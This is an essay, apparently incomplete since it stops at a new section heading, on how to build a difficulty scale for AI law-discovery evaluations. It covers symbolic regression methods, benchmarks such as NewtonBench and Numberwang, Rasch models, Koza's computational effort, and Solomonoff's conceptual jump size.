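# What makes a scientific law hard to discover from data, and how to build a difficulty scale for AI evaluations

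## Discovering a law from data, and why its difficulty matters

Discovering a law from data means finding a mathematical relation that accounts for a set of measurements, without knowing its form beforehand. Johannes Kepler did it by hand when he found that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every planet. Computer programs have done it since the 1970s, at first mostly rediscovering known laws. More recently, the task has become a common test of whether language models can do science. The testers usually write the laws of a simulated world themselves so that they can check the answers, and they label tasks easy or hard largely by judgement. It is an open question whether a task's difficulty could instead be computed from the properties of the law and its data.

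### The task

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, define the task as finding one or more general laws that summarise a set of observations. An observation might be the temperature, volume and pressure of a gas at one moment. The law is then a relation such as PV/T = k, together with the conditions under which it holds. This law is static, but others describe how a system changes over time.

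A solver (the classical program, language model or person looking for the law) can get its observations in two ways. It may receive a fixed table that somebody else collected, as in the real-data part of SciLaws-Bench, a collection of 118 problems from six disciplines introduced by *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026). Or it may run its own experiments, setting some quantities and observing the rest. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model has a fixed budget of experimental rounds to work out the force law of a simulated world, and it can switch freely between experimenting and proposing laws within that budget.

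Newton's law of gravitation makes a convenient example:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A solver that chooses its own experiments can hold both masses fixed and double the distance, and the force drops to a quarter. It can then double only one mass, and the force doubles. In a table where all three quantities vary from row to row, there may be no two rows that isolate either effect.

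Most methods treat a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends, which are called leaves. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, define the equations in their test of language models this way. For gravitation the tree looks like this:

```
            ÷
          /   \
         ×     ^
        / \   / \
       ×  m₂ r   2
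      / \
     G   m₁
```

It has four binary operators (two multiplications, one division and one power), each of which joins two branches, and five leaves (G, m₁, m₂, r and the number 2). A unary operator such as a sine or a square root would add a point to the tree but not a leaf.

The functional form of a law is the structure of its equation, apart from the values of its constants. Making the gravitational constant G ten times larger would keep the form of Newton's law of gravitation, but making force fall with the cube of distance would change it, because the exponent determines how force depends on distance. NewtonBench tasks treat such a change as a new law. Ordinary regression estimates the constants in a known form, while symbolic regression also has to search for the form.

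Recovery means finding a formula mathematically equivalent to the true one, constants aside, which is a stricter standard than predicting well. Between r = 10 and r = 11, a straight line follows 1/r² to within 0.7%, so a solver with data from that range alone could submit the line and score very well on new data from the same range. At r = 20, the same line gives a negative force, meaning the bodies would repel each other. A related problem appeared with real data in the evaluation on SciLaws-Bench, where laws that fitted held-out measurements well were not always scientifically valid.

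### The solvers

The heuristic programs of the 1970s and 1980s looked for simple patterns and built on them. Donald Gerwin's 1974 program, as Langley and Zytkow describe it, took ten noisy pairs of x and y, guessed one component of the function from the trend, subtracted it, and repeated the process on the remainder. BACON, a series of programs from the same period, used rules that compare two quantities. If the quantities rise together, the program examines their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it examines their product. For example, with the masses fixed, gravitational force F falls as distance r rises, so the program examines Fr. Fr also falls as r rises, so the program examines Fr², which stays constant, and a further rule proposes this as a law. Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reported that one version found Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's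 law of electric force, which has the same form as gravitation with charges in place of masses. These laws were already known, but King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that BACON was important because it showed that part of scientific discovery breaks down into explicit operations a machine can carry out.

Genetic programming starts with a population of formulas represented as expression trees. It favours those that fit the data and makes new ones by swapping branches between two trees or changing part of a tree at random. PySR uses this method and returns one formula for each level of complexity. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fast and popular.

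Sparse regression starts with a library of candidate terms, such as x, x², xy and sin x, and looks for a short weighted sum of them that reproduces the data. SINDy, from *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015), applies this to systems that change over time, because the equations of many such systems contain only a few terms. The fitting is fast, but the method cannot find a term that the library lacks. For example, it cannot find the law of gravitation if the library has no term like m₁m₂/r², however good the data are.

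Exhaustive search tries every formula up to a set size. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) tested 5.2 million trial functions against data on the expansion of the universe and found about 40 that described the data more concisely than the Friedmann equation, the standard one in cosmology. Exhaustive search is guaranteed not to miss a good formula within the size limit, whereas a random search has some unknown chance of missing one, as *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out. Bayesian search gives up this guarantee and samples formulas according to how plausible they are. The Bayesian machine scientist, a 2020 program, bases its initial estimates of plausibility on a large collection of existing formulas.

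Language-model agents, the newest family, work in steps. They read a description of the problem, ask for experiments, may write code to fit constants, and finally submit a formula. They fail in different ways from search programs. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorted one agent's failed attempts by cause. The agent most often failed on NewtonBench by making a claim that its own data did not support, and on a benchmark about enzyme reactions by searching too narrowly for hypotheses. About a quarter of the failures on each benchmark occurred because the agent kept a belief after recognising evidence against it.

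Any claim that a law is hard needs to name the solver, because a property that makes a law hard for one family of solvers may hardly matter to another. For example, each extra operator multiplies the number of expression trees an exhaustive search must try, while sparse regression can handle a fairly long formula if it is a sum of terms already in the library.

### Why forecasters want a scale

People forecasting when AI will do research on its own would like to use results from these tests, but a success rate means little unless one knows how hard the tasks were. Yu and colleagues ran the language model Muse-Glimmer-30B, in the same simple agent loop, on three benchmarks of law discovery. It found the right formula in 66.5% of the NewtonBench tasks and 69.1% of the enzyme tasks, but passed none of the DiscoverPhysics worlds, even with three attempts at each. The benchmarks also define success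 differently, so the laws themselves don't fully explain the zero. Still, none of these figures alone measures the model's ability to discover laws.

The spread inside a single benchmark can be even wider. On NewtonBench, the same agent succeeded on 94.4% of the easy laws when it could experiment on them directly, but on only 12.5% of the hard laws when they were embedded in a system of other equations. Its overall score of 66.5% is an average over the mix of tasks the testers chose, and the same agent would have scored lower on a mix with more hard tasks.

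Labels such as "easy" and "hard" partly help with this. Zheng and colleagues made their easy laws by altering a known physical law in one or two places, their medium laws by altering the easy ones once or twice more, and their hard laws by doing the same to the medium ones. They note that these alterations make the formula more complex and also move it further from anything in a textbook. A drop in success from easy to hard therefore doesn't show which change caused it. The labels also have no unit, so we have no reason to think that the step from easy to medium equals the step from medium to hard, or that "hard" in one benchmark matches "hard" in another. They also provide no level above "hard".

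A difficulty score would be a number computed from a task's properties, before any solver tries it, to predict how often solvers will succeed. If it worked, it would put tasks from different benchmarks on one scale. It could also show progress towards laws that no solver has yet discovered. The success rate on a very difficult law may stay at zero for years and then jump without warning. With a difficulty scale, researchers could track the difficulty at which solvers succeed half the time and see how far it remains below that of the law.

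### The Numberwang pilot

The wish for such a scale came up in the discussion of a small experiment from January 2025. In *Numberwang*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, eggsyntax and ncase (2025) wanted to know whether language models could carry out a minimal version of scientific research by themselves. They thought the answer bore directly on how soon human-level AI might arrive. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers.

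The authors wrote 60 rules about lists of integers and drew ten of them, spread evenly over their own estimates of difficulty. The easiest was that the numbers must strictly increase. Another was that the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers, and the last was that each number must be the first non-zero digit of the previous number divided by 17. Each of 11 language models saw three lists that obeyed the rule. In each round, the model proposed hypotheses, submitted five new lists to test them, and learned which ones obeyed the rule. It could continue for up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer.

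The models found 11% of the rules on average. Four models found none and five found one, while OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. In about a quarter of cases, mainly with the smaller models, the output was not in the required format, so part of the low score comes from formatting errors rather than poor reasoning. Apart from such basic errors, the main failure was confirmation bias, as the models kept testing lists that they predicted would pass. When the rule was that the length of the list must be a prime number, o1-preview concluded that a list needs at least two elements. A single list of four numbers would have refuted this, but its last two rounds of tests contained only lists of one, two or three numbers.

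Ten rules with one attempt per model is a very small sample, and the models are now two years old, but later models still show the bias to some degree. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a version of Wason's task that uses words and categories. None came close to optimal play, and the ones that tried to disprove their own hypotheses did best.

The authors' guesses about difficulty mostly agreed with the results, although one rule proved easier than they had expected. For the main experiment, they planned to randomly generate whole artificial worlds, as simple or complicated as they liked, with invented objects, properties and causal relations. This raises the question of how to measure a world's complexity. One reader hoped the project would rank models by the known physical theories they could work out, and imagined a model that was 30% of the way from special to general relativity.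 One of the authors replied that they meant to avoid copies of real laws, but that a comparison would be possible if they came up with "a principled way to characterize system complexity" and if it matched what is harder for language models, which he called a "big if".

It is the harder condition to meet. A measure of complexity is easy to define, for instance by counting the nodes of the expression tree, which gives nine for Newton's law of gravitation. Only trials with solvers can show whether laws with a higher count are harder to find. In the same exchange, the participants disagreed about a question of this kind, whether a law about acceleration is harder to find because acceleration is a second derivative.

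Another reader suspected that with better tools, such as a way to check a hypothesis automatically against all earlier lists, Claude 3.6 Sonnet could find at least 70% of the 60 rules. The author estimated a 30% chance or so of reaching an average that high after a day or two of trying. Later evidence supports the general point that better tools help, though not the 70% figure. Yu and colleagues raised one model's NewtonBench score from 46.6% to 60.9% by adding a procedure that tracks hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. Any scale fitted to success rates therefore depends on the tools the solvers had. A different reader objected that a good benchmark speeds up AI development more than any such tool, because it shows developers which directions work. The author answered that nobody can tell which safety measures are necessary without knowing what models can do. That seems right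 to me as far as forecasting goes, but it does not remove the risk of speeding up AI development.

### The properties to examine

Several properties of a law and its data could make the law hard to find, and these properties tend to occur together. For example, a longer formula usually has more variables and is less familiar. Once difficulty can be measured, later sections change one property at a time. The law of gravitation makes each change easy to picture.

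| Property | A change to the example |
|---|---|
| Size of the formula | The force gains a second term, so the tree has more operators and leaves |
| Form of the formula | A sine or an exponential of r replaces the power |
| Variables and surrounding equations | The table also lists the temperature of each body, which plays no part, or the instrument shows a quantity that depends on F through another equation |
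| Hidden variables | Nobody measures m₂ |
| Order of derivatives | The solver sees positions over time and has to work out accelerations |
| Noise, amount of data and choice of experiments | Each reading of F is off by a few per cent, there are only twenty readings, or the solver cannot choose the distances |
| Familiarity | The exponent is 1.5, so the law in the textbooks is wrong |

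## How difficulty is measured

A difficulty score predicts how hard a law will be to discover, so testers need to check it against the results of real solvers. They can measure how often solvers succeed, how many formulas a search program tests before it succeeds, or how long people take. There is no simple conversion between the units of these measures, which are logits, formulas and hours. All three also depend on what the tester counts as success, and changing that criterion can reverse the result for a task.

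### Success rates and the Rasch model

A raw success rate mixes up the task and the solver. If a strong model finds one law in 60% of attempts and a weak model finds another in 50%, the first law may well be the harder one. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a model for educational tests that separates the two. It gives every solver an ability and every task a difficulty, both on one scale:

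P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits, equals the solver's ability minus the task's difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. Each extra logit of difficulty divides the odds by about 2.7, so a 50% chance of success falls to 27% with one extra logit and to 12% with two.

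Yu and colleagues' agent scored 94.4% on easy NewtonBench tasks and 12.5% on hard ones. These scores are +2.8 and −1.9 logits, so the two groups lie about 4.8 logits apart if we treat each group as a single task. The agent's score of zero on DiscoverPhysics has no finite logit, so we learn only that the difficulty is far above the agent's ability. The scale also has no natural zero point, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Two benchmarks therefore share a scale only if they have tasks in common or some solvers have attempted both.

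The model makes the strong assumption that, for any two tasks, every solver finds the same one harder, and by the same number of logits, whatever its ability. Subtracting a solver's logits on one task from its logits on the other cancels out its ability and leaves only the difference in difficulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch's approach to the evaluation of language models, calls this requirement invariance. It treats a poor fit as information about the test items, the raters or the concept under study, and not as a reason to adjust the measurement model.

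*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a version of the formula with four parameters per question to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 questions. Besides difficulty, each question has a guessing rate, a maximum success rate, and a sharpness, which is how steeply success rises with ability. When sharpness varies between tasks, which of two tasks is easier can depend on the solver's ability. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and sharpness 1, and task B has difficulty 0.5 and sharpness 3. A solver of ability 0 succeeds on A 50% of the time and on B 18%, while a solver of ability 2 succeeds on A 88% of the time and on B 99%. The extra parameters may not be worth this complication. In the same study, a neural network built on the one-parameter formula predicted 79.7% of the test answers correctly, against 80.0% for the four-parameter version.

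Which tasks are hard sometimes depends on the solver. *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (2019) compared genetic programming with a program that draws formulas at random, on 100 problems. It scored both methods by R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the first twenty problems, which had no functions of a single argument such as sine, genetic programming had a median R² of 0.94 and random search 0.69. The other eighty allowed such functions and looked more complex, but random search did far better on them than genetic programming did, and better than it had done on the first twenty. The paper attributes this to a larger share of the possible formulas fitting well in those problems.

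Language models only partly agree on which problems are hard. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models attempted 58 word puzzles, and the average correlation between two models' rankings of the puzzles was 0.457, where 1 would mean the same order. The ranking of the solvers can also change from one set of problems to another, which the Rasch model doesn't allow either. OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beat its o3 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports scores of 6% for o4-mini and 22% for o3 on one set of formal proofs. The software described in *An Item Response Theory-based R Module for Algorithm Portfolio Analysis* (2024) labels algorithms "anomalous" if they do very well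 on difficult problems and struggle with easy ones.

A common scale for law discovery may still be possible, but researchers should estimate difficulties separately for, say, genetic programming and language-model agents, and check that the two rankings agree before pooling the results.

### Search effort

The effort a program spends before it finds a law is a more physical measure. John Koza proposed the best-known version in his 1992 book on genetic programming. A run starts from a random population of M formulas and replaces it with a new generation again and again. Let P be the probability that a run has found the law by generation i, counting from zero. If we start R independent runs, all of them fail with probability (1 − P)^R. To have a chance z of at least one success, we need

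R = ceil( ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P) )

I = M (i + 1) R

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. Each run tests M formulas in each of i + 1 generations, so I is the total number of formulas tested. Koza's computational effort is the lowest value of I at any generation, because it can be cheaper to stop early and start afresh.

For example, a search might use a population of 500, run to generation 50 and need a 99% chance of success. If 20% of runs succeed, the number of runs needed, R, is 21, and the search tests 500 × 51 × 21 = 535,500 formulas. If only 2% succeed, R is 228 and the total is about 5.8 million.

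The success rate in this example falls by 2.5 logits, and the natural logarithm of the effort rises by 2.4. The two measures change by nearly the same amount when success is rare, because R is then close to 4.6/P. They differ more on easy tasks. Raising P from 50% to 90% is a step of 2.2 logits, but it only cuts the number of runs from seven to two, a drop of 1.3 in the logarithm. If no run succeeds, both the logit and the effort are undefined.

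Effort also depends on the program and its settings as much as on the law. *The Reliability of Confidence Intervals for Computational Effort Comparisons* (Walker, Edwards and Messom, 2007) reports an effort of 33,299 for finding x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, based on 1,000 runs with a population of 500. *An Empirical Study on the Accuracy of Computational Effort in Genetic Programming* (Barrero, R-Moreno and colleagues, 2011) reports 117,000 for the same formula and population size. The second paper's program could also use sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, which the formula doesn't need, though other settings may have differed too. The papers also calculate effort slightly differently, with the first multiplying by i + 1 and the second by i, but this difference is far too small to explain the 3.5-fold gap.

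Critics have mostly objected that the statistic is unreliable. Peter Angeline, as cited by Walker and colleagues, pointed out that Koza gave a single number with no confidence interval, which makes comparisons inconclusive. When Walker and colleagues added intervals, even the 80% interval had an average width of 56% of the true effort. Christensen and Oppacher (2002), in *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming*, calculated that the statistic underestimates the true effort by 25% or more at common settings. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, so a researcher who repeats a published experiment with more runs may be unable to match the published result. Niehaus and Banzhaf (2003), in *More on Computational Effort Statistics for Genetic Programming*, also traced systematic errors to small numbers of runs.

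Barrero and colleagues measured this by running three standard problems 100,000 times each, and one that took more computation 5,000 times, then drawing small samples from the results. With few runs, they found errors in the computational effort of up to 50%, depending on the problem. Fernández Barrero (2011), in *Reliability of performance measures in tree-based Genetic Programming*, concluded that researchers should stop using computational effort and report the success probability or the average number of evaluations to a solution. This advice seems sound for a difficulty scale, since the success probability, P, is the only uncertain quantity in Koza's formula, and the rest of the calculation can magnify an error in it.

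A language-model agent may submit only a handful of formulas and spend most of its effort on reasoning and experiments, so the natural units of difficulty would be tokens or rounds of experiment rather than formulas submitted.

### Human time and human success

The time a person takes to complete a task is an easy measure to understand, and the evaluation group METR uses it for its time horizons. It is hard to collect for scientific laws. Few people can do the harder tasks, and they are expensive to hire. A physicist may recognise a textbook law at a glance, so the time measures memory. If participants may use a program such as PySR, the time partly measures the program. People who give up have no finishing time, so averaging only those who succeed makes the hardest laws look easier than they are. The time the original discovery took is not a good substitute, because scientists such as Kepler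 had to calculate by hand.

People and models may find different things hard. The evidence is mixed and comes from question answering and puzzles, not law discovery. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from language models' answers and found that on most data sets it correlated weakly or not at all with human measures. Even where experts had rated questions as easy, medium or hard, each rating included roughly equal numbers of questions from every level of difficulty for models. If the same is true of laws, testers' labels are a poor guide to which laws an agent will discover.

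*The Shared Word* (2026) found more agreement between humans and models on which Dutch word puzzles are hard. The language model Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. The agreement is weaker among the strongest models, though, as GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong.

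*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. It compared people's response times with the number of tokens models used to reason, on 100 puzzles. Within one family of puzzles, such as mazes, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens. Across all the puzzles, the correlation was negative. Arithmetic took people the most time of any family and took every model the fewest tokens, while mazes took the models the most tokens and took people less time than average. Human time might therefore rank a set of similar force laws quite well but mislead when comparing a force law with, say, a reaction rate.

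### What counts as success

Testers of symbolic regression programs use three main criteria: recovery of the correct formula, a small error on new data from the same range as the training data, or a small error outside that range. A 2022 competition built on SRBench, a standard benchmark for these programs, shows how much the choice of criterion matters. *SRBench++*, by de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, describes five kinds of task with known formulas, each at several levels of difficulty. Teams submitted their programs without seeing the tasks. Each program had ten runs per data set, with one hour per run for up to 1,000 data points and ten hours for up to 10,000.

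| Task | How the organisers made it harder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the exact formula | Added a logarithm, a division, or a division and a sine | Exact recovery only at the two easiest of four levels |
| Ignore ten irrelevant variables out of twenty | More noise | No program recovered the formula free of irrelevant variables |
| Ignore columns holding noisy copies of parts of the formula | Three, four or five such columns | Two programs avoided them in every easy run, but the best formula at the hard level used three |
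| Predict outside the training range | More noise | R² often below zero, even at the easy level |
| Find the curve behind noisy data | More noise | Five programs stayed fairly accurate throughout |

The recovery task started from 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1. At the medium level the organisers divided this by 0.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 1, and at the hard level they also added a sine to the numerator. Most programs had an R² above 0.9 at all four levels, so by prediction error even the hard formula was fairly easy. However, no program recovered the exact formula in any run at the medium or hard level. One program, uDSR, recovered it in every run at the two easiest levels. Because uDSR's recovery rate drops straight from 100% to 0%, the results can't be used to estimate how many logits apart the levels are for it.

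Some of those failures came from the test itself, which used algebra software to check whether the submitted and true formulas differed only by an added constant or only by a constant factor. A formula that differed by both would fail, and so would one with a slightly wrong constant elsewhere. At the medium level, the program Operon found a formula that, according to the organisers, becomes the true one if two constants, 0.19 and 0.21, are both set to 0.2. That formula might have passed a test that ignored the values of constants, and the medium level would then have looked easier.

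The extrapolation task shows the opposite problem. Its formula was erf(0.22x) + 0.17 sin(5.5x), where erf is a smooth step that climbs from −1 to 1. The programs trained on x between −15 and 15 and had to predict values for x up to 40. Many found the step but missed the small ripple from the sine. With noiseless, evenly spread data, the step alone has an R² of about 0.98 in the training range. Beyond 15 the step is flat, so all the remaining variation comes from the ripple, and the R² of the same formula drops to about 0, although its error never exceeds 0.17. A formula that drifts off by 0.5 there scores about −17. The same law can therefore count as nearly solved or as a complete failure, depending on the range of x used for testing.

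In three of the five tasks, "hard" meant more noise on the same formula, so the levels differ in their data rather than in the law to be discovered. De Franca and colleagues explain that they could not test the tasks in advance without risking bias, and they acknowledge gaps between the levels. They also found that no program was best on every criterion.

### Tests for a scale

For a difficulty score to be "principled", as the author of the Numberwang post wanted, it has to pass four tests.

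The easiest requirement for a difficulty score to meet is that testers can compute it in advance. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) sorted 120 problems into easy, medium and hard sets using only the number of operations in the true formula and the range the data came from.

The order of difficulty should be the same for different solvers. Researchers can check this by estimating task difficulties separately for each family of solvers and correlating the rankings. Some disagreement will be due to chance, particularly with few attempts per task, so they should first split one solver's attempts in half and compare the rankings from each half. If the families disagree more than the two halves do, each family needs its own difficulty score.

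Equal steps on the scale should mean equal changes in the log-odds of success. A count of nodes in the expression tree would meet this requirement only if going from 5 nodes to 10 lowered a solver's log-odds by as much as going from 25 to 30, which should not be assumed. Testing this requires a fixed criterion of success and tasks that solvers sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

The last test is whether the score predicts success on laws that were not used to build it. Researchers should hold back whole families of laws for this test, because a score fitted to some of NewtonBench's altered versions of gravitation, for example, could predict success on the others without capturing anything general about difficulty. The score should also predict success more accurately than a baseline that uses each solver's average success rate for every task.

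## The size of the formula

Testers can count the operators in a formula before any solver tries the task, so size is an obvious measure to include in a difficulty score. Longer formulas should also be harder to find, because trying every candidate takes time exponential in the length of the solution (*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, 2025). But most solvers don't try every candidate, and an extra operator seems to add much less difficulty for them than this suggests.

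### Counting the formulas

An expression tree with n binary operators always has n + 1 leaves. The number of possible shapes for such a tree is the nth Catalan number, which is 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and 132 for n from 1 to 6. If the solver has b operators and L leaf symbols to choose from, then

number of trees = Catalan(n) × b^n × L^(n+1)

With four operators and four leaf symbols, this gives:

| Operators in the formula | Trees | Growth from the row above |
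|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | |
| 2 | 2,048 | 32 times |
| 3 | 81,920 | 40 times |
| 4 | about 3.7 million | 45 times |
| 5 | about 176 million | 48 times |
| 6 | about 8.9 billion | 50 times |

The growth factor keeps rising slowly towards 64.

These counts exaggerate the difficulty, because many trees express the same formula. Newton's law of gravitation has four binary operators. If the solver has five operators (plus, minus, times, divide and power) and five leaf symbols (G, m₁, m₂, r and 2), there are 27.3 million trees of that size. Of these, 594 equal Gm₁m₂/r², since the factors can come in any order, the division can come early or late, and r × r can replace r². A program that drew four-operator trees at random would therefore need about 46,000 draws on average to find the law, not 27 million. Holt, Qian and van der Schaar (2024) note in *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* that such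 equivalences build up rapidly as a formula gains variables or terms. The number of correct trees therefore often grows with the length of the formula, along with the total number of trees.

Bartlett and colleagues saw the same effect in their exhaustive search. Their program used eight symbols: one variable, one adjustable constant, the reciprocal and five binary operators. It covered trees of up to ten nodes, which can hold at most four binary operators. It found 5.2 million trees, not far from the table's 3.75 million for up to four operators, although the symbols differ. After the program merged duplicates, 134,234 distinct formulas remained, about one for every 39 trees, and 119,861 of these had constants to fit.

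Merging duplicates reduces the computation needed for the search, but that computation still grows exponentially. A full run up to ten nodes takes about 200 CPU-hours, according to *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, and even far more computing power would add only about one node. Bartlett and colleagues found that each extra node multiplies the time to generate the formulas and remove duplicates by about 1.5 times the number of symbols, or 12 with eight symbols. This step took 46 minutes on 196 cores for ten nodes, so at the same rate it would take about 22 years for fifteen. Better algorithms may help more than faster computers, since the developers expected a planned rewrite to raise the limit to about 13 nodes.

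A limit of ten nodes still allows many physical formulas. A straight line or a power law takes five nodes, and the Friedmann equation takes seven. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), whose search had to stop at eight or nine nodes, observes that formulas from a range of physical problems are typically small enough for exhaustive search.

A solver that searches at random can miss even a small formula. In one test, the exhaustive program and five others received 100,000 noiseless points from the bell curve of the normal distribution, which can be written as a seven-node formula. The exhaustive program found that formula. Operon found the bell curve as an eleven-node formula with superfluous constants, and the other four, including PySR, returned only approximations.

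### What NP-hardness implies

Papers on symbolic regression often explain its difficulty by calling the problem NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves the claim in its title by starting from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to decide whether copies of given whole numbers can add up exactly to a target. With 6, 10 and 15, a target of 31 is possible, but 29 is not. The proof turns each puzzle into a regression task with a single row of data. In this example, the variables take the values 6, 10 and 15, the output is the target, and addition is the only operator. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that solved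 every regression task quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly. The result still holds if the solver may add a constant, because adding a second row of zeros to the data forces the constant to be zero.

The theorem is about the worst cases in an infinite family of tasks. It has almost no bearing on a single law, because a fast program can print that law and ignore the data. The hard cases also look nothing like physics, with one or two rows of data, many variables and very large numbers. If the numbers are small, a standard method solves the puzzle quickly. In the theorem, any formula that fits the data counts as a solution, but recovering a law requires the right formula.

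Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the proof covers only sums, and they offer another that includes functions such as sine. The objection does not undermine the original theorem, because the list of allowed operators is part of the task and can contain only addition. Their own proof has a gap, because it needs to turn every case of a known hard problem into a regression task, and they assert that this is possible but don't show how.

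*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) distinguishes learning a function that sorts a string from working out how fast any algorithm could sort it. A difficulty score for laws measures the effort of finding a law, so NP-hardness doesn't contribute a number to it.

### From size to effort

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of algorithmic probability, proposed a numerical measure. Suppose a solver assigns a prior probability to each candidate formula, and the right formula has probability p and takes time t to generate and test. Solomonoff called t/p the conceptual jump size. Grace Solomonoff writes in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* that the term comes from an analogy with human problem solving. Ray Solomonoff had used the ratio as a rough estimate of how long a search would take, but had no proof that a search could be that fast.

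Leonid Levin published a search procedure in 1973 that supplied the basis for a difficulty scale. The solver sets a time budget, T, and tests each candidate for no longer than its probability times T, so a candidate with a probability of 1% gets at most 1% of T. If nothing works, the solver doubles T and starts again. It reaches the right candidate once T exceeds t/p, where t is the time needed to test that candidate and p is its probability. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) puts the total search time at less than 2t/p and says that no other method can be more than twice as fast if these probabilities reflect everything the solver knows about the problem.

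The conceptual jump size grows exponentially with the size of a formula if the prior treats all symbols alike. With n symbols, each equally likely at every node, a formula of k nodes has probability 1/n^k. The logarithm of the jump size is then

ln(t/p) = ln t + k ln n

For the law of gravitation, with nine nodes and eight different symbols (three operators and five leaves), k ln n is 9 × ln 8, or 18.7 nats. Adding a binary operator also adds a leaf, so the formula gains two nodes, or about 4.2 nats. This is close to the growth in the table of trees, where a factor of 50 corresponds to 3.9 nats. When success is rare, each nat of search effort adds about one logit of difficulty, so each extra operator should add up to four logits for a solver with no other guidance.

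A solver that has learned something about the domain needs a much smaller jump. Solomonoff gives the example of a machine that learns arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76". The machine has seven symbols, and the program it needs uses three of them (first number, second number, add), so the program starts with a probability of 1/343. After many similar examples, the machine learns which symbols come first and second, and that a plus sign goes with "add", so the program's probability approaches one. This shrinks the jump by almost 5.8 nats, even though the rule is as long as before.

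Shortening the code can greatly reduce the search time for longer programs. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Finding it would take about 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine can use experience with earlier problems to halve the length of the code, the probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes less than two minutes.

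The conceptual jump size therefore measures how hard a problem is for a particular machine at a particular point in its training. It is only an upper bound, because the machine may find a quicker solution than the one its trainer has in mind. Testers can compute it in advance for a simple program with an explicit prior. Solomonoff expected that as machines became more complicated, trainers would no longer be able to do this and would have to infer what a machine had learned from which problems it solved easily. Language models are already at that stage, so a difficulty scale for them has to be based on success rates.

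### The choice of code

The size of a formula depends on which symbols are available. If tangent is available, tan x takes two nodes and two different symbols, so its code length is 2 × ln 2 = 1.4 nats. If the solver has only sine, cosine and division, it must write sin x / cos x, which takes five nodes and four different symbols, for a code length of 5 × ln 4 = 6.9 nats. Both describe the same relation between x and the output, but the second description is 256 times less probable.

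The choice of universal computer matters little for long descriptions but could matter a lot for short laws. A fixed set of instructions translates programs for one universal computer into programs for another, so the two code lengths differ by at most the length of those instructions. That difference is small next to a description of a million bits, but the law of gravitation takes less than 19 nats, and the instructions could easily be longer than that.

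The prior can also favour some combinations of symbols over others. The formulas sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same symbols and get the same code length from k ln n, but physicists often meet sums of sines and almost never a sine of a sine. Harry Desmond's review of exhaustive search, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a prior learned from how often each combination of operators occurs in a collection of successful formulas.

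He applies both priors to cosmic inflation, a burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the very early universe. The unknown is a potential, V(φ), which determines how the expansion proceeds, and only three measured numbers constrain it. With the k ln n prior, the best formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is short but unlikely to follow from any sensible theory of particle physics. With a prior learned from published models of inflation, the best formula was θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²) for one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) for another, where θ₀ and θ₁ are adjustable constants. The measurements were the same throughout, and the prior had such a large effect partly because there were so few of them. A prior has less influence when the measurements clearly favour one formula.

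When scoring difficulty, testers should therefore count nodes using the operators the solver has, and publish the list of operators. Otherwise two benchmarks could assign different sizes to the same law. A language-model agent that writes its own code has no fixed list, so any count for it is a convention, which testers should justify by how well it predicts success.

### Evidence from people

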